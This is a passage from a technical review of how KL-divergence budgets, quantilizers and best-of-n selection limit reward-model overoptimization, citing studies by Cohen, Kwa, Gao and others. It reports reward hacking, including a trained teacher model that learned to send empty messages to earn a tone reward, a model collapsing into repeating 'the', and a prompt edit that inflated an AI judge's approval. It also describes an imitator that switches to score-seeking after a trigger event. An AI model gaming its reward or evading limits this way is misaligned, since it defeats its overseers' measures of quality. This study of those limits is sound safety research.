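In a test on summarizing posts, judged by GPT-4o, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline at the usual settings and DPO won 55.8%, which is not a significant difference. χPO's advantage in this test was that it tolerated bad settings. With a penalty ten times weaker and four passes through the data, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%.

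### Coverage when selecting among samples

The same quantity limits what selection can achieve without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study algorithms that draw outputs from a base model and choose one using an imperfect reward model. They prove that for every such algorithm, there is a case in which it falls short of a comparison policy by at least

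¼ ε √C,

for coverage coefficients of 16 or more. More computation can't remove this loss, because it comes from errors in the reward model. If the comparison policy samples from the top thousandth and the reward model has a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can be at least 0.08.

Best-of-n can reach this limit if n is well chosen and the comparison policy has a small maximum density ratio. If only the average ratio C is small, it can do worse than the limit. It also gets worse once n is too large, because it increasingly selects outputs that the reward model overrates.

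Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that applies a chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling. It first draws a batch of outputs to find a threshold t at which the average of (score − t)/β, counting negative values as zero, is 1. It then draws new outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to this quantity. In the five-output example with β = 0.05, the threshold is 0.576. Outputs a and b are never accepted, and c, d and e become 4.5, 6.9 and 8.5 times as likely. Above the threshold, the density ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The algorithm reaches the theoretical limit with a suitable β, and drawing more samples doesn't make it worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new algorithm's leveled off.

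A KL penalty can do equally well if the reward model's errors are benign. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to the scores before taking the best of n, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As n grows, the result approaches the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces. If the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution and the noise has the right scale, the loss is at most 3ε√C, which matches the limit of Huang and colleagues up to a constant factor. This fits the pairing of divergences and averages, since normal errors have finite exponential averages. However, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the noise scale. With a range of 5 and a noise scale of 1, Jain and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 10,000 or more.

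## Fifth view: no distance from a base makes selection safe

Every bound so far depends on a fact about the base distribution P, such as how often its outputs do harm. Skeptics doubt that anyone can rely on such a fact once an optimizer is searching for high scores. They think an optimizer can stay close to P and still do things nobody would have approved.

### A base that only imitates people

Developers who want a trustworthy base usually train a model to predict what people do, then use the model as P. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that using an imitator in place of the trusted people undermines a KL budget. Let T be the distribution of the trusted people's actions. Training the imitator makes KL(T‖P) small, and the budget keeps KL(Q‖P) small, but KL(Q‖T) can still be large.

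Suppose the trusted people (T) never cause a certain harm, and the imitator (P) causes it one time in a million. KL(T‖P) is then about a millionth of a nat, so the imitation looks almost perfect. But KL(Q‖T) is infinite for any optimizer Q that ever causes the harm, and a limit of 6.91 nats on KL(Q‖P) allows Q to cause it with 55% probability.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator to explain why a good one would give any probability to things people never do. The ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Programs that predict the observed actions well gain weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

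Any program that predicts people well has a counterpart that behaves exactly like it until some event E first happens, and then pursues the highest score. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can favor one over the other. If the counterpart is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at 2^−Δ times the original program's weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives score-seeking behavior a weight of at least 2^−Δ.

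An optimizer can exploit this by imitating people until E happens and then switching. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits gets as close as desired to the highest achievable score after E. Δ is the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the score, E and a number that sets the target, plus a constant for the search code.

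The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes simple new events scarcer, but very slowly, because reaching time step T is itself a new event and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their proof also implies that a quantilizer's cap doesn't solve the problem. It shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the score-seeking policy gives it, so the max-divergence is also at most Δ bits.

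The theorem alone doesn't show that a ten-nat budget fails. If Δ were 20, the imitator might turn to score-seeking only about once in a million times after E, as in the running example. But 20 bits is less than three characters of text. A 100-character program takes 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the 6 to 10 nats developers have used as budgets. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the divergence an optimizer needs, so the real figure could be much lower.

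### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested a real imitator, the open-weight language model Mixtral 8x7B. They had it write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies had a positive tone. A second model rated the tone from 0 to 1.

A fixed KL penalty for each token didn't work. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. The experimenters instead built a network that took a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input and kept within it. The budget was 10 or 20 nats for 256 tokens.

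When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher's first few empty messages used much of the 20 nats. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to further empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

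GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the one with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total divergence budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. This did not make the teacher behave more normally. It sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, because an optimizer can diverge once to enter a simple pattern and then stay in it with little further divergence.

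They also suspect that the trained teacher is further from real conversations than from the model. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. They did not measure how real teachers behave, so this is a guess. The 10-nat teacher was also silent only part of the time, which lowers its divergence from real teachers. They acknowledge that the experiment left one step of the theory untested. The theorem relies on score-seeking itself having a short description, whereas silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward.

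### Measuring the imitator, or making it ask

The engineer with the verified pool can answer much of this argument, because her bounds don't involve trusted people. Her P is the generator, and the one-in-a-million base rate already includes the generator's errors about people. Harm still grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But a base rate measured on familiar tasks may not hold in situations new to the generator.

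It may not hold for an unusual prompt either. Carey notes that a prompted language model resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt keeps only the texts that begin with it and makes each of them 1/q times as likely. If one text in a trillion begins with the prompt, a harm could become a trillion times as likely as in ordinary text.

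An imitator may also be much safer alone than with an optimizer on top. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and argues that each one fails.

Cohen and colleagues propose to repair the base by making the imitator pessimistic, using a design from Cohen and Hutter's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

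Suppose two hypotheses remain. According to one, a person would always take the ordinary action. According to the other, the person would take it 70% of the time and do something harmful the other 30%. The pessimistic imitator takes the ordinary action with probability 0.7, never does the harmful thing, and asks for help with probability 0.3. The minimum rule for copyright is similar, but instead of asking for help, it rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which can make a very unlikely output certain.

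If the true hypothesis is among those kept, then P(x) ≤ T(x) for every action x. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is therefore at least Q(x)/T(x), so KL(Q‖P) is at least KL(Q‖T). This makes a KL budget measured from the imitator at least as strict as the same budget measured from the trusted people. The same is true of a cap on the density ratio.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. That weight halves with every bit in the hypothesis's description, so α may have to be tiny. The imitator would then keep very many hypotheses and often ask for help. Requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

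Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. They also concede that staying close to human behavior may limit how far an agent can surpass people. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. According to another comment, people can't always extrapolate rewards to new situations either, so it isn't obvious that imitation is more limited than reward. The response was that rewards probably extend further than behavior does. For example, a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it are ones they would never have taken.

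### A flaw close to the base is cheap to exploit

Even when the base is known perfectly, the distance an optimizer moves from it doesn't determine the direction. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, one of which the scorer mistakenly gives a 1. One optimizer can move the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which makes the overrated output, listed second, less likely. Another can move them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which makes it more likely. The first has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the base and the second only 0.013, so ranking optimizers by how far they can move would put these two in the wrong order.

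Wahi also returns to the five outputs, whose true rewards are 0, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, and adds a second score. The original score overrates the rare output e by 0.9, and the second overrates output a, which makes up half of the base distribution, by the same amount.

| | Original score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Most overrated output | e | a |
| Its base probability | 0.5% | 50% |
| KL divergence if selection always returns it | 5.30 nats | 0.69 nats |
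| KL divergence of best-of-4 | 0.57 nats | 0.49 nats |
| True reward after best-of-4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The base distribution has a true reward of 0.31. Best-of-4 doubles it under the original score but reduces it to nearly zero under the second, where the divergence is slightly smaller. As reweighting gets stronger, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls under the original score, while under the second it falls from the start.

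Restricting the optimizer helps with only one of the two flaws. Wahi models a limited prompt edit as an optimizer that can adjust only one number, which shifts probability along a fixed direction through the five outputs. Under the original score, this optimizer can't put all the probability on e, and it ends with a true reward of 0.60. Under the second score, it ends with a true reward of 0.04, at a divergence of only 0.44 nats from the base.

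Small edits can have this effect in real systems. Wahi reports that one prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. A limit on how many words an editor may change therefore can't replace a limit on divergence.

These examples show that divergence alone can't rank methods, but they don't contradict the bounds, which only limit how bad things can get. A flaw near the base is also easier to find before optimization starts. Someone who reads ten draws from the five-output base has a 99.9% chance of seeing output a at least once. Making that output certain takes only 0.69 nats, compared with 13.82 nats for a one-in-a-million harm. A low base rate for harm is therefore already information about where the harm lies in the base distribution.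 But reading draws helps only if the reader can recognize a bad output, and the engineer often can't.

### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits of output

Another argument compares quantilizing with an older safety idea: letting a powerful optimizer output only a few bits. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output n bits, give or take a small constant c. Anyone who distrusts a superintelligent optimizer limited to a few bits of output should therefore distrust the quantilizer too.

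One half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. The optimizer's n bits act as a program that specifies a strategy. Suppose the base distribution picks programs at random, so that any strategy with an n-bit program has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c). A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) samples only from the top 2^−(n+c) of the base. Since the optimizer's best strategy takes up at least that share, everything the quantilizer returns scores at least as well.

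The other half shows that the optimizer can also find a strategy in the quantilizer's top fraction. A pseudorandom number generator can produce a fixed list of strategies that look like random draws from the base. About one in 2^n of them is in the top fraction. The chance that none of the first 8 × 2^n is in that fraction is about e^−8, or 0.03%. The optimizer can therefore output the position of a good strategy on the list, which takes n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to use it.

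Only the first half needs a base that is spread over programs. If the base is a robot's random motor commands, nearly every draw makes the robot twitch on the floor, and q must be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. Suppose instead that the base imitates people who use a joystick to get the robot to make coffee, and who succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 then picks from the better human attempts. The equivalent optimizer has 2 bits, but it can use them only to choose among a few human-like attempts, not to write a program of its own.

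In the running example, ten bits can select one of 1,024 draws from the generator. This is essentially best-of-n, with the same limit of about 0.1% on the probability of harm. Its safety comes from the draws, not from restricting the channel to ten bits.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, even if the base picks programs at random. A strategy that is certain to do harm and has an n-bit program would add at least 2^−(n+c) to the base rate of harm. With n = 10 and c = 5, that is about one in 33,000. If the base rate is one in a million, no ten-bit program can specify such a strategy. The quantilizer's guarantee and the safety of the narrow channel therefore both depend on the base rate of harm being low.

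The argument is stronger when combined with the one about imitators. An ideal Bayesian imitator weights its hypotheses by program length, so in a new situation it assigns some probability to short programs even if it learned only from people. So a base that looks human on familiar tasks could behave partly like a base of random programs on unfamiliar ones, and a base rate measured on the familiar tasks would not show this.

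### When high scores require harm

Sometimes the only way to get a very high score is to do harm, and then no choice of q gives an output that is both excellent and safe. Suppose 99% of outputs are mediocre and score 0.3, 0.9% are good and score 0.8, and the remaining 0.1% score 1.0 but are all harmful.

| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.1% |
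| 10% | 0.35 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 100% |

The quantilizer returns mostly mediocre outputs at 10% and only harmful ones at 0.1%. Someone might accept 1% as a compromise if the harm were mild. Without the good outputs that score between the mediocre and the harmful ones, no setting would offer a compromise, and the fault would lie mainly with the score.

All of this is consistent with the quantilizer's bound. In every row, the probability of harm equals the base rate divided by q, which is the most the bound allows. For the top thousandth to be entirely harmful, at least one output in a thousand must be harmful under the base. In the running example, the base rate is one in a million, so harmful outputs make up at most a thousandth of the top thousandth, however closely harm and score are linked. If an engineer found that every output there was harmful, her estimate of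 the base rate must have been too low by a factor of at least 1,000.

Another design samples from all outputs whose score is within some margin of the maximum, instead of from a fixed fraction of the base. It avoids mediocre outputs, but it is more likely to return only harmful ones. In the example, a margin of 10% leaves only the harmful outputs. This design also has no fixed cap on the density ratio, because the share of the base within the margin could be arbitrarily small.

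Changing the goal may work better. If an AI system is asked to make one paperclip, gets no credit for making more, and has suitable tools, a safe plan would earn nearly the full score. Many similar plans probably would too, so high scores would no longer be confined to a rare and harmful group of plans.

Carey's experiments give mixed evidence on how often quantilizing finds good outputs between imitation and full optimization. In one task, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the optimizer stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line. In another, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three tasks, but only the one with q = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat imitation. On the other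 two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Part of the shortfall may come from training, since the quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the intended distribution.

*When to use quantilization* describes the favorable case as one in which some fairly common actions are much better than the average demonstration. If scores barely differ between actions, moving away from the base adds risk and gains little. The discussion below the essay raises another problem, using the example of a school that hires teachers at random from those whose students score above some threshold. This works if only a fixed, small amount of measured performance comes from teaching to the test. But teachers who know the rule can all start teaching to the test, which changes the base distribution before the school selects anyone.

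## Do harm and scoring error have heavy tails?

A KL budget limits expected harm only if very large harms are exponentially rare under the base distribution, whereas a cap on the density ratio limits it as long as the average harm under that distribution is finite. The choice between them therefore depends on how often extreme harms occur. The scorer's errors also matter, because optimization favors high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

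A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail otherwise. Adult heights have light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Financial returns have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues note, and a market can move more in one day than in months of ordinary trading.

Two hypothetical losses, each averaging $2, show the difference between light and heavy tails. The first has an exponential tail and exceeds x dollars with probability e^(−x/2). A loss above $40 is 22,000 times rarer than one above $20, and a loss above $80 is 485 million times rarer than one above $40. The second follows a Pareto distribution and exceeds x dollars with probability 1/x², for x above 1, so doubling the threshold makes a loss above it only four times rarer.

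### A higher mean for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget can't limit the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. For any budget, however small, and any target value, however high, some distribution within the budget has a mean above that value.

To build one, choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and keep the relative proportions on each side of t unchanged. The values above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t, or c, to the mean. Before the change they contributed almost nothing, since the original mean was finite. If F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most

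(c/t) × ln( 1/F(t) )

once t is large. For an exponential tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence settles at a constant. For a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The table applies this to the two losses, with c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Pareto: new mean | Pareto: KL (nats) | Exponential: new mean | Exponential: KL (nats) |
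|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | $21.8 | 0.60 | $12.0 | 4.7 |
| $1,000 | 1% | $22.0 | 0.082 | $12.0 | 4.9 |
| $1 million | 0.001% | $22.0 | 0.00015 | $12.0 | 5.0 |

The Pareto mean rises by 20 instead of 10 because Pareto losses above t average 2t. A larger c would raise the mean further, and a high enough t would again bring the divergence close to zero. But a cap of 1,000 on the density ratio limits the expected Pareto loss to $63, the average of the worst thousandth of losses.

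Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models by reweighting whole texts according to their scores. A model with a maximum output length can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call scores effectively heavy-tailed if the scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. A distant maximum changes little. For example, if the Pareto loss could never exceed $1 million, the figures in the $1,000 row would stay the same to the precision shown.

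### What a very high score reveals

Suppose the score is the sum of true utility and an error. If the error has a heavy tail and true utility has a light one, a model can get a very high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Its average true utility is then almost no higher than the base model's, because such a small divergence can't raise the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the theorem, which shows that optimization can produce almost no gain in true utility but leaves open whether it also does harm.

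They also prove that average true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed and has no upper limit. The score is the sum of utility and error, so the exponential weight that the ideal model gives each output is the product of one factor for utility and one for error. Because utility and error are independent, the utility factor raises average utility just as it would if there were no error. For example, if utility and error are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1, a budget of 6.91 nats raises average utility by 6.6 and average error by 1.7.

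The results are similar when an optimizer keeps only outputs above a high score, as the engineer with the verified pool does. If the independent error has a much heavier tail than utility, the average utility of the remaining outputs approaches the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility again grows without limit.

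*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) studies the case where true quality has a maximum, including when errors have exponential tails. Suppose half of all programs are correct, with a true quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. To reach a very high score s, an incorrect program needs an error of s, but a correct one needs only s − 1. The share of correct programs at that score depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

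| Distribution of the error | Odds that a program with an extreme score is correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | grow without limit | approaches 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Power law | approach 1 to 1 | approaches 50% |

If scoring error follows a power law, an extreme score is almost no evidence of whether the program works. The outputs the engineer kept would then be little better than random draws. Selection would be no more dangerous than before, though, because her cap would still hold the probability of harm to 0.1%.

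### Errors that depend on quality

These results change if the error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normally distributed, and the scorer makes normally distributed errors only when utility is between −1 and 1. Almost all of the highest scores then come from outputs in that range. As the threshold rises, average utility approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the best outputs in the range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Average utility still doesn't grow without limit.

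Light-tailed errors can make selection worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually returns the worst outputs as n grows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error is independent of value. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur on low-value outputs, and the expected value at a given large error is lower when the error's tail is lighter.

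Heavy tails can also reverse the relationship between score and value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, score and true value can be negatively correlated among the top scores. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected true value falls without limit in the worst cases.

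### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

They checked the tails with probability plots and the Hill estimator. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values that a reference distribution would give. When the reference is exponential, a heavy tail bends the curve upward and a tail lighter than exponential bends it downward. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest scores to a cut-off just below them. If the tail falls as 1/x^k, the estimate stays near 1/k over a range of cut-offs.

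The Pythia model's scores for random text looked normal. Starling's scores for Llama's text did too, with an exponential plot that bent downward and a Hill estimate that never settled. Starling's scores for random text were less clear. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest values, which would match a tail of 1/x^5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the text a language model would actually write, and concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails.

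*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But it calls a prompt's tail "heavy" when many answers score close to a fixed maximum, so its result doesn't contradict the others.

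A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and samples of this size can't reveal much about one-in-a-million outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top-scoring millionth of outputs changes the average quality of best-of-n by at most n millionths of the quality range, so the average quality of the best of 1,000 draws would be almost the same with or without the flaw. They advise against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest n tested.

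They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. With a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues measured, keeping the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points.

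The spread of the top scores did no better than chance at predicting where a smaller n would help. The reward model's accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones predicted this well, and so did the fraction of top-scoring answers that were correct. This makes it hard to judge a scorer by the shape of its score distribution, because the failures depend on which outputs get the high scores.

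### Experiments with artificial heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent utility and error, for n up to 65,536. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error in most cases, so the score tracked utility well for ordinary outputs. With normal errors, utility kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, utility rose at first, and in five of six cases it began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed errors from a Lévy distribution, selection never produced a clear gain in utility.

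They also trained a language model with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its outputs were mostly that word, and the reward passed a billion. The theorem proves only that such a model exists within a KL budget, but this experiment shows that ordinary training can find one like it.

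Zhang and colleagues made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, quality, judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. They also prove that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the average reward if the reward's tail falls like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Such a tail can be heavier than exponential but is lighter than any power law.

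The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because every run used the same penalty strength, and at equal strength a higher order penalizes the same change in behavior at least as much as a lower one. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

### Clipping the score

Developers can remove a heavy tail from a score by capping it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of limiting rewards when training Gemma2-2B. A language model judged Gemma's answers after reinforcement learning against its answers from before, with an adjustment for length.

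| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the reward minus that of a reference answer | 70.8% |

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1. Clipping around a running average failed, possibly because the ceiling rises with the model's rewards. In another run, a fixed ceiling reduced exploitation of the reward model.

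This is good evidence that bounding rewards helps, but weak evidence that heavy tails caused the failures. Fu and colleagues suspect that large rewards destabilized the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training. The sigmoid helped less with a training method that has no critic. It also did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training, and its benefits were less evident on Qwen3-4B-Base, which was stable without it.

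A fixed ceiling on the score also limits density ratios under a KL penalty. The reweighting formula gives each output a density ratio of e^(s/β)/Z. If a share w of the base distribution reaches the ceiling m, then Z is at least w × e^(m/β), so no density ratio can exceed 1/w. If one output in a thousand reaches the ceiling, the ideal model stays within the quantilizer's cap of 1,000, however weak the penalty. A trained model might exceed that cap, because all outputs at the ceiling have the same score and training could settle on just one of them.

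Squashing the score with a sigmoid doesn't help the engineer if she selects by rank. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n returns the same output after any strictly increasing change to the scores. The same is true of a quantilizer. A hard ceiling does make a difference, because the outputs that reach it are tied and selection among them can be random.

### Harm has no such ceiling

Clipping a score doesn't reduce the damage an output can do, and it may hide that damage from the optimizer. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. If its rewards have a fixed range, it has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Suppose one strategy earns $1 on 99% of days and loses $1,000 on the rest, while another earns 50 cents every day. The first loses about $9 a day on average, but with rewards clipped between −1 and 1, it averages 0.98 and scores higher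 than the second.

The experiments above measured scores or quality, so they provide little evidence about the tail of harm. That tail would be difficult to measure even if the engineer could recognize every harm. If losses follow the Pareto distribution from earlier, a sample of 16,000 outputs from the base distribution has only a 1.6% chance of including a loss above $1,000. Yet raising the probability of such losses to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats from the base distribution.

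Calculating the Donsker–Varadhan bound from the sample could give false confidence, because the average of an exponential of harm is finite in every sample even when the true average is infinite. Hahami and colleagues warn that such estimates become unstable for heavy-tailed rewards and suggest quantile-based measures instead. These are more stable, but they can't provide information about losses missing from the sample.

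Without good evidence that extreme harms are exponentially rare, the engineer shouldn't rely on a KL budget. Even with that evidence, the budget may be too loose. It is too loose in the running example, even though harm there is either 0 or 1 and so has no heavy tail.

A cap on the density ratio cannot guarantee a finite average loss if the average is already infinite before any selection, as it is when the probability of a loss above x falls only as 1/x. No other restriction on how far the optimizer moves from the base can guarantee one either. The engineer would have to limit the damage directly, for example by running the programs in a sealed environment or giving them a fixed amount of money to spend.

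## Does measured divergence predict failure?

The bounds so far describe the worst an optimizer could do within a budget. Experiments show what optimizers did, usually by plotting output quality against KL divergence from the base distribution. When the scorer, task and optimization method are fixed, the curves are regular enough to predict where quality will peak. Changing any of these moves the peak, so a divergence that was safe in one experiment does not reliably indicate what will be safe in another.

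### A large scorer in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout an experiment would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure quality.

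The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small scorer's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's flaws reduce it later. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at 3 nats, the gain is gone by 12. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

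Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger scorers allowed more optimization before the peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was the same for scorers of every size, but β fell as they grew. Even a small fall in β moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. If α/β rises from 3 to 3.3, for example, the divergence at the peak rises by 82%. The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

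These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the small scorer rated much higher than the sponge and the gold scorer rated at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold scorer rated at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold scorer is flawed too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold scorer's labels and what people want.

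### Equal divergence, unequal optimization

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training can also increase divergence by changing a model in ways that affect neither score. Conversely, a tiny, well-targeted change could alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

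The small scorer's score was a better scale for comparing the two methods. When quality was plotted against it, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the model settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small scorer's score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

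Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the model. This slows the drift from the original model, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. If a developer resets the reference model partway through training, the explicit penalty similarly limits the distance from a recent model but not the total distance from the original.

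Replacing the scorer should also move the peak. Suppose developers train a fresh scorer for each of k equal stages, α and β stay the same, and the distances d add up. Under the formula, the peak would then be k times as far away, at k² times the KL divergence (16 times for four stages). Gao and colleagues derived the formula for this case but didn't test it.

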